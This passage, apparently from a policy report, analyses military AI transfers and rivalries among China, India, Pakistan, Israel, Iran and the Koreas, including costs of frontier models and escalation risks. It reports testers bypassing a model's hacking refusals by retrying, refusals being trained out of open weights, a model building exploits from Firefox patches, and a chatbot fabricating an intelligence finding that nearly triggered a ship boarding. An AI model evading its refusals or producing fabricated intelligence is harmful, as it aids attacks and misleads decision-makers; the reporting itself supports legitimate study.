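A cloud service is much easier to withdraw, because it runs on the supplier's computers and the supplier can close the account. The supplier can stop live intelligence just as quickly, and the client cannot stockpile it, since yesterday's picture of a moving missile launcher is of little use. In March 2025 the United States suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and resumed it when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

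Skills are the hardest form of support for a supplier to take back, because the pilots and programmers its technicians trained can keep working and teach others after the technicians are called home.

### Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200

The Israeli military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to an Associated Press investigation described by Fortune. The military used Microsoft's Azure cloud platform to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance. It could then cross-check the results with its own targeting systems.

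On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform since 2022. The system captured millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said officers had used the recordings to prepare air strikes in Gaza. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, leaked Microsoft documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Dutch servers, though some of it may have belonged to other units. Microsoft (2025) responded that its standard terms forbid this kind of surveillance, and hired a law firm to investigate.

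That September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain subscriptions held by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Smith did not say how many subscriptions were disabled or name the unit, which The Guardian identified as Unit 8200. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and the ministry kept its licences for Windows and Office.

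By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands, within days of The Guardian's first report, according to a later Guardian article quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That speed is plausible, because a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy all 11,500 terabytes in about 11 days. Microsoft took about seven weeks to investigate and act.

Intelligence sources said that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions, so the destination is unconfirmed. There is somewhat more evidence that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud infrastructure to Amazon and Google by May 2026, based on unattributed estimates in Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*. Microsoft was left mainly with simple applications such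 as desktop software. Its contract with the ministry was due for renewal at the end of 2026, and both sides reportedly wanted a smaller one.

Israel had prepared an alternative in 2021, when it awarded Amazon and Google a government cloud contract called Nimbus. The companies agreed to build data centres in Israel, beyond the reach of foreign regulators. According to Globes, the contract is also believed to make it hard for them to cancel service to the government. If so, Microsoft's decision pushed Israeli military work towards suppliers that are less able to withdraw service.

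Microsoft also had trouble finding out what it was supplying because its investigators, to protect customer privacy, examined the company's own business records and never opened the military's files. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. When the investigation closed in June 2026, the company promised stricter checks before it signs contracts with security agencies, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026). Such checks may prevent some misuse, but they would not reveal how a customer later used the service.

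Smith presented the decision as the company's own and said that Microsoft "is not a government or a country". Employees had protested against the contracts, and the data on European servers exposed Microsoft to European privacy law. The case therefore shows that an American company can withdraw a service from an ally's army. It is weak evidence of whether Washington would do the same, and the United States went to war alongside Israel five months after Microsoft's decision.

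### What Russia gives Iran and North Korea

Russia exchanges military support with Iran and North Korea. Iran supplied the Shahed drone, which Russia now builds and modifies for its war in Ukraine. North Korea has sent ammunition and soldiers. In return, Russia can offer parts, intelligence and what it has learned from several years of drone warfare, but the evidence for what it has actually provided is uneven.

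The physical evidence is strongest for Russia's own capability. The Nvidia module that Ukraine found in one of Russia's Iranian-designed drones in 2025 was connected to a thermal camera, so the drone could recognise a target and steer itself through the final approach without satellite navigation. Russia therefore had a version worth sending to Iran, but Recorded Future found no public proof that it did.

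Photographs from 4 March 2026 seem to show pieces of a drone near Jebel Ali port in Dubai, with a Cyrillic serial number that analysts traced to a Russian factory in Izhevsk. If the pictures are authentic, Iran was using Russian-made drones within days of the start of the war. Nobody has confirmed where the pictures came from, and the serial number doesn't show whether the drone used AI.

Several claims rest on officials or documents that outsiders cannot check. The Wall Street Journal reported that Russia had sent components to improve the drones' communication, navigation and targeting, along with tactical advice. An American defence official said only that Russia "might be" providing drones that use AI to fly without a signal. The Economist described a confidential ten-page proposal in which Russia offered Iran fibre-optic drones, drones guided through Starlink terminals, and training.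 The proposal alone does not show that Russia supplied any of these. The Starlink drones would also depend on SpaceX, an American company that could try to disconnect them.

The evidence that Russia has passed AI-based tactics to Iran is even weaker. A Ukrainian air force colonel said in April 2026 that Russia was using AI to devise new flight plans for its drones. Recorded Future considers it plausible that Russia shared this method with Iran, but found no public confirmation. If Russia did share it, it could not take the knowledge back.

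Russia may have more control over air defences. In November 2026 The Times of Israel relayed a Telegraph report that Iran was negotiating for Russia's S-400 system and had asked President Vladimir Putin for weapons. The only source was an unnamed Iranian official, who was optimistic about the sale. If the official was right about the talks, Russia was still withholding a system Iran badly needed after American and Israeli strikes destroyed much of its air defence.

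North Korea's soldiers are the best-documented part of its exchange with Russia, since both governments acknowledged them in 2025. Their combat experience is also the transfer Russia is least able to reverse. The two countries' 2024 treaty promises AI cooperation, but that does not show that Russia delivered anything. North Korea's fibre-optic drones do not prove it either, because its soldiers could have learned about them at the front without a formal transfer.

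### Turkish drones for Pakistan, Israeli drones for India

Turkey and Israel both sell drones to South Asia, though neither is a great power. The Turkish manufacturer Pasifik Teknoloji, a listed company, disclosed the largest recent deal to investors in a filing of 19 September 2026, carried in Bloomberg HT's *PASIFIK DONANIM* (2026). According to the filing, the company signed a three-year agreement the day before with NRTC, a Pakistani state electronics company, for 100,000 small attack drones called Merküt, 500 larger attack drones, 35 unmanned helicopters and 250 autonomous ground units for support and observation.

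An earlier filing with KAP, Turkey's disclosure platform, announced a framework deal in May with an unnamed "friendly and allied country". It listed 500 ground units, twice the number in the later filing. The company says that between the two filings, the products passed field tests and the buyer's pilots received training.

The filings are good evidence that the company signed an agreement, but weaker evidence that Pakistan will receive 100,000 drones. The manufacturer describes a "Sales, Distribution, and Local Assembly/Production Agreement" and gives no price, so the number may be a target rather than a firm order. Production and delivery had not yet begun. To finish in three years, the two companies would have to make about 90 Merküts a day, and this is Pasifik's first defence export.

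The Merküt also needs little AI. A pilot steers it through an onboard camera, and it can fly for 20 to 30 minutes and up to 8 kilometres away, according to RTVI's *Турецкая компания заключила сделку на поставку 100 000 дронов-камикадзе в неназванную страну*. Proximity sensors can set off the warhead without the operator. From Pakistani territory it could hit Indian border posts, but not airbases or missile sites far behind them.

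A drone with such a short range could reach further if someone carried it across the border. In *Beyond Conventional War*, Syed Ata Hasnain, a retired general who commanded Indian troops in Kashmir, worries that cheap drones could help militants strike deep inside India again. He notes that in 2024 border guards seized 294 drones along the Punjab frontier, where smugglers use them to carry drugs and weapons. He gives no evidence that Pakistan intends to pass Turkish drones to militants. If Pakistan did pass them on, Turkey would have even less control over them than over those in Pakistani army stores.

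Turkey's control over the army's own supply depends on whether "local production" comes to mean assembling imported parts or making them. ARY News' *Turkiye plans to set up military drone factory in Pakistan* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report on a separate plan for a factory in Pakistan that would assemble Turkish drones from imported parts. Turkey could stop such a factory by withholding the parts. But Habertürk's *Pasifik Teknoloji, 100 bin kamikaze İHA ihracatı yapıyor* reported in May that Pasifik's chief executive has said he also wants a joint venture and technology transfer. If Pakistan learned to make the parts itself, Turkey would lose most of its control.

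Pasifik's subsidiary Titra signed preliminary agreements with two Turkish companies in May to reduce its dependence on foreign motors, according to Dünya's *Pasifik Teknoloji (PATEK) yeni anlaşmalarını duyurdu*. Until it succeeds, a country that makes the motors could disrupt Pakistan's supply without selling anything directly to Pakistan.

India's purchases from Israel are older and include Heron surveillance drones and Harop loitering munitions. India's Adani group and Israel's Elbit Systems opened a joint drone factory in Hyderabad in 2018. As in Pakistan, domestic assembly protects India from a supply cut-off only if it can make the components itself or buy them elsewhere. Indian industry fell short during the May 2025 fighting, which suggests that it still needs foreign help.

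### Brake or escape?

One claim about these transfers is that dependence lets patrons restrain their clients. This is most convincing for services that a client needs every day and cannot replace quickly. If China was sending Pakistan live intelligence in May 2025, as Indian officials say, Pakistan could hardly have replaced it during the four days of fighting. A patron's refusal to replace lost drones would have mattered much less, because both armies already had enough weapons to fight for that long.

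A patron that could restrain its client by withholding support may not want to. Washington shared Israel's war aims in 2026, and Russia has reason to keep North Korea satisfied while it needs North Korean ammunition and soldiers. Each time a supplier withdraws a service, it also gives its other customers more reason to copy their data and sign a contract with a second supplier.

Israel has reduced its dependence on Microsoft without becoming independent of the United States, because Amazon and Google are American too. The terms of Nimbus, Israel's cloud contract with those two companies, might stop them from leaving, but could not protect Israel from an American law or export order. Israel's move away from Microsoft therefore does not show that clients gain enough skill and alternative supply to escape dependence on an outside power.

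Pakistan has gone further by buying from both China and Turkey, although a Turkish attack drone cannot replace a Chinese fighter or satellite. Iran designed the Shahed before Russia improved it, so Iran could keep making drones if Russian help ended, but it has no comparable substitute for the S-400. Clients can therefore replace cheap drones more easily than satellites, advanced air defences and large-scale computing. A patron could do most to slow attacks that depend on these harder-to-replace systems, if it acted before the client had copied the data or hit the targets.

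The table gives the degree of control for each transfer, judged by what the supplier could still withdraw after delivery.

| Supplier | Client | Item | Degree of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Israel | Cloud storage and AI services | High over the service; none over data already moved |
| Amazon and Google | Israel | Government cloud in Israel | Probably low for the companies; higher for Washington |
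| Russia | Iran | Drone parts and tactical advice, both reported | Low after delivery; Russia can refuse further parts |
| Russia | Iran | S-400 air defences, reportedly under negotiation | High before delivery; moderate afterwards, through missiles and spare parts |
| Russia | North Korea | Combat experience | None |
| China | Pakistan | Fighters and missiles; possibly live intelligence | Moderate over weapons, through spare parts; high over any live intelligence |
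| Pasifik Teknoloji (Turkey) | Pakistan | Attack drones and local assembly | Moderate while Pakistan needs imported parts; low if it makes its own |
| Israeli companies | India | Surveillance drones and loitering munitions | Moderate, through parts and replacements |

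## Whether regional rivals race for frontier AI or for borrowed applications

Most of the AI that outside powers supply to regional militaries is for specific tasks, such as transcribing intercepted calls or guiding a drone, whereas MAIM concerns frontier models. MAIM would apply directly to one of the four rivalries if either side were training such a model, and it would be much harder to operate if both sides were racing to do so. People often say that regional rivals are in an AI race, but they rarely define the term.

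### A test for an AI race

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormal growth in military spending by two or more states with roughly comparable capabilities, caused by their military rivalry and not by domestic pressures. Military budgets normally grew by 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grew by more than 10%, and sometimes by as much as 25%. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) applied this definition to military AI and found no race, mainly because the sums were too small. One estimate put American spending on defence AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget.

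That estimate is now old, and published budgets for India and Pakistan do not separate military AI from other spending. A more practical test for an AI race between two states is whether each increases its effort in response to the other's, by more than commerce, prestige or a third rival would explain.

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson devised equations for this kind of reaction. For state A,

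change in A's effort = *a* × (B's effort) − *m* × (A's effort) + *g*.

Here *a* is how strongly A reacts to B, *m* is how much the cost of A's existing effort holds it back, and *g* covers every other motive. State B's equation has a reaction *b* and a restraint *n*. A race requires both *a* and *b* to be above zero. The two efforts keep growing if *a* × *b* is greater than *m* × *n*, and level off if it is smaller.

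Suppose, with invented figures, that India adds 10 units to its military AI budget every year because of China, and Pakistan adds 3 because of India. After five years, India's budget is up by 50 and Pakistan's by 15. India would have spent the same amount if Pakistan had spent nothing, even though a chart of the two budgets would look like a race.

Commercial motives are often the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The think tank CEPA points out that profit drives innovation in AI and that the leading companies are not building weapons. Good evidence of a race would therefore be an order or budget that followed a rival's AI purchase, was justified by that purchase, and paid for something with little commercial use.

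### What a frontier model costs

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive training run to date cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, and that the largest run drew more than 100 megawatts of electricity. Both estimates use data up to the summer of 2026 from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

The cost of a training run includes only the part of the hardware's working life that the run uses. A state starting from nothing would have to buy or rent the hardware. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At the same rate, a 100-megawatt data centre would cost $3.8 billion, slightly more than the $3.5 billion of public money in South Korea's frontier programme.

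Companies at the frontier also pay for many smaller experiments and for serving their customers. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than Pakistan's annual defence budget. At that rate, the five-year budget of India's national AI programme would last about ten days, and the $115 million that Iran has earmarked would last about one day. This comparison somewhat overstates what a government would need to spend, because it could train a model without offering it to millions of users.

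Staff are expensive too. An earlier study by Epoch AI attributed 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models to research staff, 47–67% to hardware and only 2–6% to energy. Cheap electricity is therefore a small advantage, but a country with frequent power cuts, such as Iran, would struggle to train a large model whatever it paid for electricity.

Analysts measure computing power in equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia chip. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, to reach about 1.1 million H100 equivalents that summer. By November the site could draw about 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A training run that drew 100 megawatts on similar chips would therefore use nearly 120,000 H100 equivalents. This figure is rough because Epoch's estimates are uncertain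 and other sites use different chips.

India had about 45,000 subsidised GPUs of several types in June. Even if each matched an H100, that would be well under half of what such a run needs. The 100,000 expected by the end of 2026 would come closer, but they belong to several companies, and a training run needs closely connected chips. South Korea has better prospects. Its government is buying 35,000 processors, and Nvidia plans to supply up to 260,000 to the government and Korean companies together. That would be enough for a large run if the companies gave up their share for it.

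Of the seven states, only China has sites on Epoch AI's June list of large AI data centres. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and the two Koreas have none. The absence of the other six is weak evidence, because by September Epoch's data covered only about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to its *AI data centers*. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January. Huawei's site at Horinger has about 81,000 and cost an estimated $6.4 billion, according to Epoch's *AI data centers updates*, but it has only 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

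The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a state that bought a fixed number of chips would have half as much computing power relative to the largest site after seven months. If India reaches 100,000 GPUs on time, its pool will have grown slightly faster than the largest site's computing power, but it started at only about 4% of that level.

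### What open-weight models change

A state that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download an open-weight one, adapt it to its own language and data, and run it on a closed military network. The developer never sees the questions asked there, and other governments cannot use sanctions to take the model back.

The developer also loses control over how people use the model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, notes that the developer of a closed model can monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this once the weights are public, and users can often train away a model's refusals. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

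A downloaded model still needs hardware, and the best open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer. But smaller models catch up fairly quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards were a year or less behind the frontier. Even a heavily sanctioned state can obtain a few such cards.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones depend on the test. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January on its general capability index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

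The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested it in simulated company networks, including one where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

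AISI warns against applying these results to abilities other than hacking. They don't measure how well an open-weight model would identify a missile launcher in a satellite image or translate an intercepted call. AISI also says the results are not a prediction of whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. In a newer estimate published in October, Epoch AI put the lag in hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

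Military use of open-weight models is hard to document because a model running offline leaves its developer with no records. The best-documented uses of language models in these conflicts involve closed models. American forces used Anthropic's Claude in the Iran war, and an Iranian hacking group used Google's Gemini, which is how Google learned of it. A military could run an open-weight model on a system like the Indian army's AI cloud, which has no outside connection, but that does not show that India does so.

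### Seven states compared

| State | Frontier ambition | Applications in use | Source of models | Rival behind the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Trains frontier models, with much less computing power than American companies | Border sensors; robots and drones in exercises | Chinese companies | Mainly the United States; India and Taiwan for some systems |
| India | State-funded models, far from the frontier | Air defence, border surveillance, support for artillery | Home-built models; foreign open-weight models on sale | Pakistan and China |
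| Pakistan | Military effort centres on applications | Drones and networked warfare in air force exercises | Mostly undisclosed; China and Turkey supply equipment | India |
| Israel | Military effort centres on applications | Choosing targets and planning strikes | Its own systems; American cloud and AI services | Iran and armed groups such as Hamas |
| Iran | Wants to be among the top ten AI powers by 2032 | Hacking and propaganda; AI-guided drones claimed | National platform; foreign chatbots | Israel |
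| North Korea | Sanctions block large purchases of chips | Fake job applications and hacking; AI-guided missiles claimed | Mostly foreign models | South Korea and the United States |
| South Korea | State programme from March 2027, aimed at matching China's best open models | Command software and office work | Korean models trained on American chips | North Korea for military systems; no single rival for the frontier programme |

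None of the four rivalries meets the test for a race in frontier AI. China is the only one of these states with models near the frontier, and there is no sign that it trains them in response to India. India may want to keep up with China, but a race requires each side to respond to the other. South Korea has a frontier programme, but it measures its models against American and Chinese ones, and North Korea has no comparable project.

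The result is less clear for applications. Pakistan's military AI responds to India's, while India's responds at least partly to China. Iran describes its 2032 goal in national and economic terms, and expects AI to contribute 12% of its GDP. But its effort to put AI into weapons sped up after clashes with Israel began in 2024, according to The National. Israel does not seem to be responding to Iran's AI, since it uses its own mainly to find missiles, commanders and nuclear sites. If the test counted AI that a state buys in response to a rival's missiles or drones, both pairs of rivals would come closer to meeting it.

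*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes military competition in AI as a "security dilemma", in which steps that make one state safer make another less safe. This could lead to a competition in speed, in which one army lets machines make decisions faster and its enemy feels it has to do the same, until neither side's commanders can keep up. Even an unverified claim of greater speed may be enough to start this. India says its Akashteer air-defence network decides faster than any other, and a Pakistani planner who cannot check this may prefer to assume it is true.

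Armies that feel they are falling behind may also cut back on testing. The American military was under pressure to meet its schedule for the V-22 aircraft and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The United States was not racing a rival to field the V-22, so India or Pakistan could be more tempted to skip tests after another round of fighting.

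### Will applications be enough?

These states have so far fought without frontier models of their own. Pakistan and Iran had their main successes with weapons that need little AI, while Israel could rent general-purpose models and build its own targeting software.

Applications can still be expensive. The retired general who called for sovereign military AI in The Indian Express wants a data platform modelled on Ukraine's Delta, which helps drones hit a target within a couple of minutes of detecting it. The general would spend at least 40% of India's military modernisation budget of about 2 trillion rupees on new technology. This comes to roughly 800 billion rupees a year, nearly eight times the national AI programme's five-year budget. The general expects the change to give India "combat overmatch" against Pakistan, but aims for less against China.

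Hacking is the best reason to think that the frontier will matter in regional conflicts. A border camera whose AI is six months out of date still detects most intruders, but an unknown software flaw is valuable only until someone repairs it. In a hypothetical case, one state's model finds a flaw in its enemy's air-defence network in January. The enemy relies on open-weight models, which can't find the flaw until July, and then takes two months to repair it. The first state therefore has eight months in which it could shut down the network.

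Some tests suggest the gap is still wide. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rated GLM-5.2 as probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI later jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3. It did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

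GLM-5.3 came closer. In August Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would withhold the model's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at finding known flaws but trailed them at turning flaws into attacks. In October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had used published Firefox fixes to build working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

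The Firefox result matters for regional militaries because it means that an attacker does not always need to be the first to discover a flaw. A published repair shows roughly where the flaw was, and an army that updates its computers slowly may remain exposed for months. Against such an army, a borrowed model could be good enough. AISI's results cannot be assumed to hold for well-defended networks, because its simulated networks had no staff trying to stop the attack.

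The evidence favours borrowed applications for the kind of fighting these states have done so far. Hacking could make access to a frontier model important, but a state can get access without training the model itself. South Korea or Israel could ask an American company for early use of its best model, much as Z.ai gave selected security partners early use of GLM-5.3. A six-month lead would then depend on which customers a foreign company or government trusted. India would have a harder choice, because it competes with China and has no single patron. Its case for training its own frontier model would become much stronger if American companies restricted their best hacking models and Chinese companies stopped releasing theirs.

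## How a regional crisis could draw in the United States and China

When regional militaries use AI from American or Chinese suppliers, Washington and Beijing gain another stake in their wars. Catalytic escalation occurs when a regional crisis draws in a great power, whether by a weaker state's design or by accident. A client may escalate to bring in its patron, or a treaty or garrison may commit the patron in advance. A patron can also enter by mistake because it misreads events. Any of these could bring American and Chinese forces into direct confrontation.

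### Escalating to summon a patron

In *Nuclear Strategy in the Modern Era* (2014), the political scientist Vipin Narang describes how a weak nuclear state can deliberately draw in a patron. A state with what he calls a catalytic posture has a few bombs, or parts it could assemble quickly, and does not admit to having them. When it is losing a war or expects an attack, it starts preparing them in a way its patron's intelligence services will notice. The patron does not want a nuclear war in the region, so it sends weapons or presses the enemy to stop. This works only if the patron cares about the region and is strong enough to change the outcome. Narang's cases are Israel until the end of the Cold War, South Africa in the 1980s, and Pakistan from the mid-1980s until shortly before its 1998 tests.

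Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and Israel lost ground and many tanks and aircraft in the first days. Narang argues that Israel then readied its Jericho missiles where American intelligence could see them, and that this helped persuade President Richard Nixon to order a large airlift of arms, which began on 14 October.

A 2013 study by the American research organisation CNA concluded that Israel probably did take some precautions with its missiles, but found no good evidence that Israel meant them as blackmail. The Soviet Union had begun its own airlift to Egypt and Syria several days earlier, which gave Washington reason enough to help Israel. One witness recalled that Prime Minister Golda Meir refused when her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, suggested preparing a nuclear demonstration.

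The war did bring the superpowers close to a clash, but the cause was Israel's success on the battlefield, at a time when it no longer needed rescuing. By 24 October a ceasefire had broken down and Israeli troops had surrounded an Egyptian army. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send forces on his own. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide and pressed Israel to let supplies through.

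The evidence for Pakistan is weaker. In the spring of 1990, during an uprising in Indian-administered Kashmir, India and Pakistan both feared an attack. In May, President George H. W. Bush sent Robert Gates, his deputy national security adviser, to both capitals, and the tension eased. The journalist Seymour Hersh claimed in 1993 that American intelligence had seen signs of Pakistan moving nuclear weapons towards its aircraft. Narang treats the episode as a catalytic signal that worked. But the former American ambassadors in Islamabad and New Delhi later said they knew of no evidence that Pakistan had readied nuclear weapons, and ordinary fear of war could explain the Gates mission.

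If Pakistan did send a signal, it gained little. Gates reportedly told its leaders that they would lose a war and should not expect American help. In October Washington cut off most aid to Pakistan because Bush could no longer certify that the country had no bomb. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan the year before, so the United States needed Pakistan less.

American involvement followed a nuclear alarm in both the Israeli and Pakistani cases, but this does not show that either client meant to draw Washington in. An Israeli or Pakistani order to make preparations visible to Washington would be much better evidence, but no such order is public. AI might make such signalling easier, since software that searches satellite images could spot preparations that a patron would once have missed. The software might also mistake routine maintenance for a signal.

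### Who stopped the fighting in May 2025?

Pakistan resembled a catalytic state in one respect in May 2025. On 10 May, the day it announced a meeting of its nuclear command authority, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Pakistan's army chief. Pakistan may have meant the announcement for Washington, but it could also have been warning India. American officials were already worried. Vice-President JD Vance had said on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business", but he called Modi the next day.

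Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did. Pakistan thanked him and later nominated him for the Nobel Peace Prize. India acknowledges the American phone calls but denies that they amounted to mediation. It says the call that ended the fighting came from Pakistan's head of operations. Trump says he used trade as a threat, which India also denies.

All three governments have reasons for their accounts. Pakistan wants outsiders involved in the Kashmir dispute, India has insisted since 1972 that the two countries settle it between themselves, and Trump wants credit for ending wars. The calls probably helped each side learn that the other was ready to stop, but there is much less evidence that they changed India's decision. If Clary is right that India no longer thought more strikes were worthwhile, American diplomacy probably hastened an ending that was likely anyway.

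China's foreign minister also telephoned both governments on 10 May and later claimed that China had mediated too, which India rejected. The crisis therefore drew both great powers into diplomacy, with much the same aims. Pakistan could still conclude that nuclear danger reliably leads Washington to intervene diplomatically. India may deny outside mediation partly to discourage that belief. Pakistan also remembers Kargil, when Washington got involved and took India's side.

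### Treaties and troops

Korea is the only one of the four rivalries in which the United States and China have defence treaties with opposite sides. The American treaty with South Korea dates from 1953, and about 28,500 American troops are stationed there, so a large North Korean attack would probably kill Americans on the first day. Under its 1961 treaty with North Korea, China must give immediate military help if another state attacks the North. The United States and China fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953.

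China's promise to defend North Korea may depend on who starts the war. In 2017 an editorial in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, argued that China should stay neutral if North Korea attacked first but step in if the United States and South Korea tried to overthrow the North's government. A pre-emptive strike under South Korea's Kill Chain plan would make it hard to say who attacked first. Suppose Seoul concluded from AI-assisted surveillance that a launch was minutes away and destroyed the missile on the ground. Beijing would see a South Korean strike on North Korea, and it might not believe a computer's assessment from Seoul or Washington.

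Neither great power has that kind of obligation in the other three rivalries. The United States has no mutual defence treaty with Israel, so it joined the wars of 2025 and 2026 by choice. Its troops in the Gulf still gave Iran targets and put their host countries at risk. China has not promised to defend Iran or Pakistan. On the Indian border, China is already one of the rivals, and the United States has no treaty obligation to defend India.

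### The Chinese cargo ship

A regional crisis can also draw in a great power without a request or a treaty. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) reports that the US military prepared to act against a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring, during the war with Iran, after an intelligence report claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

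The mistake began when an analyst asked a chatbot about information from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which officers treated like any other. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and stopped the operation.

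Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* shows that some parts of this account have more support than others. Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Only one said the report "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. That distinction may not matter much, because a former senior official told CNN that the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones.

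The Pentagon did not reply to CNN. A Defense Department official later told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). Other news organisations have mostly retold CNN's account, so their articles are not independent evidence. Four sources make the basic story credible, but no document or named witness supports it.

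It is harder to judge how close the incident came to war. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port, which found no such chemicals. China was angry, but there was no fighting. Washington could make this kind of mistake without chatbots, and searching a ship need not lead to war. An armed boarding without China's consent would have been more dangerous, especially if anyone on the ship had resisted.

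The war with Iran also created more opportunities for such a mistake, because someone had to assess every ship that American forces turned back or redirected. If software helps with those assessments, even a low error rate could eventually lead to another confrontation with a Chinese crew.

In the Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that China and the United States need ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises. He said this would not require them to share algorithms or military models.

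### Automation bias

Automation bias can make people miss a problem because a machine did not flag it, or follow a machine's advice when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, they noticed it 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without one.

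In the cargo ship case, the analyst seems to have followed wrong advice. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, while most accounts attribute it to the chatbot. Both descriptions are fair, because the chatbot's error reached the military only after a person accepted it.

Automation bias explains less about the officers who prepared the operation, because they thought they were reading a colleague's work. The standard format hid where the claim had come from, so they had no reason to check it as they might have checked a chatbot's answer. A label on AI-assisted reports might have prompted them to check before any aircraft took off. American officials told CNN that there is no single standard for verifying what these tools produce.

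Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. A survey experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, suggests that experience with AI may matter as well as age. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little trusted it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. The participants were members of the public, not intelligence analysts, so the result may not apply fully to a military headquarters.

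Training would help less if analysts had no time to use it. Some intelligence officials said the rapid spread of AI was pressuring analysts to produce reports faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. One source said similar fabrications had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence services. In O'Connor's article on the Iran war, the researcher Joseph Chapa points out that armies adopt AI to speed up decisions, but checking its output slows them down again. Brianna Rosen, a former adviser to the US National Security Council, warns in the same article that a machine may already have chosen which information and options a person sees. A commander who can only approve or reject the result then has less control than the procedure suggests.

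### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

The chatbot in the ship incident got a fact wrong, but a language model could also mislead a government by recommending escalation. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even a government that keeps this promise could use a model to compare its options.

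In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two rival nuclear superpowers. Each pair met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total. On every turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. These did not have to match, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time and had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the other side could not tell when this had happened.

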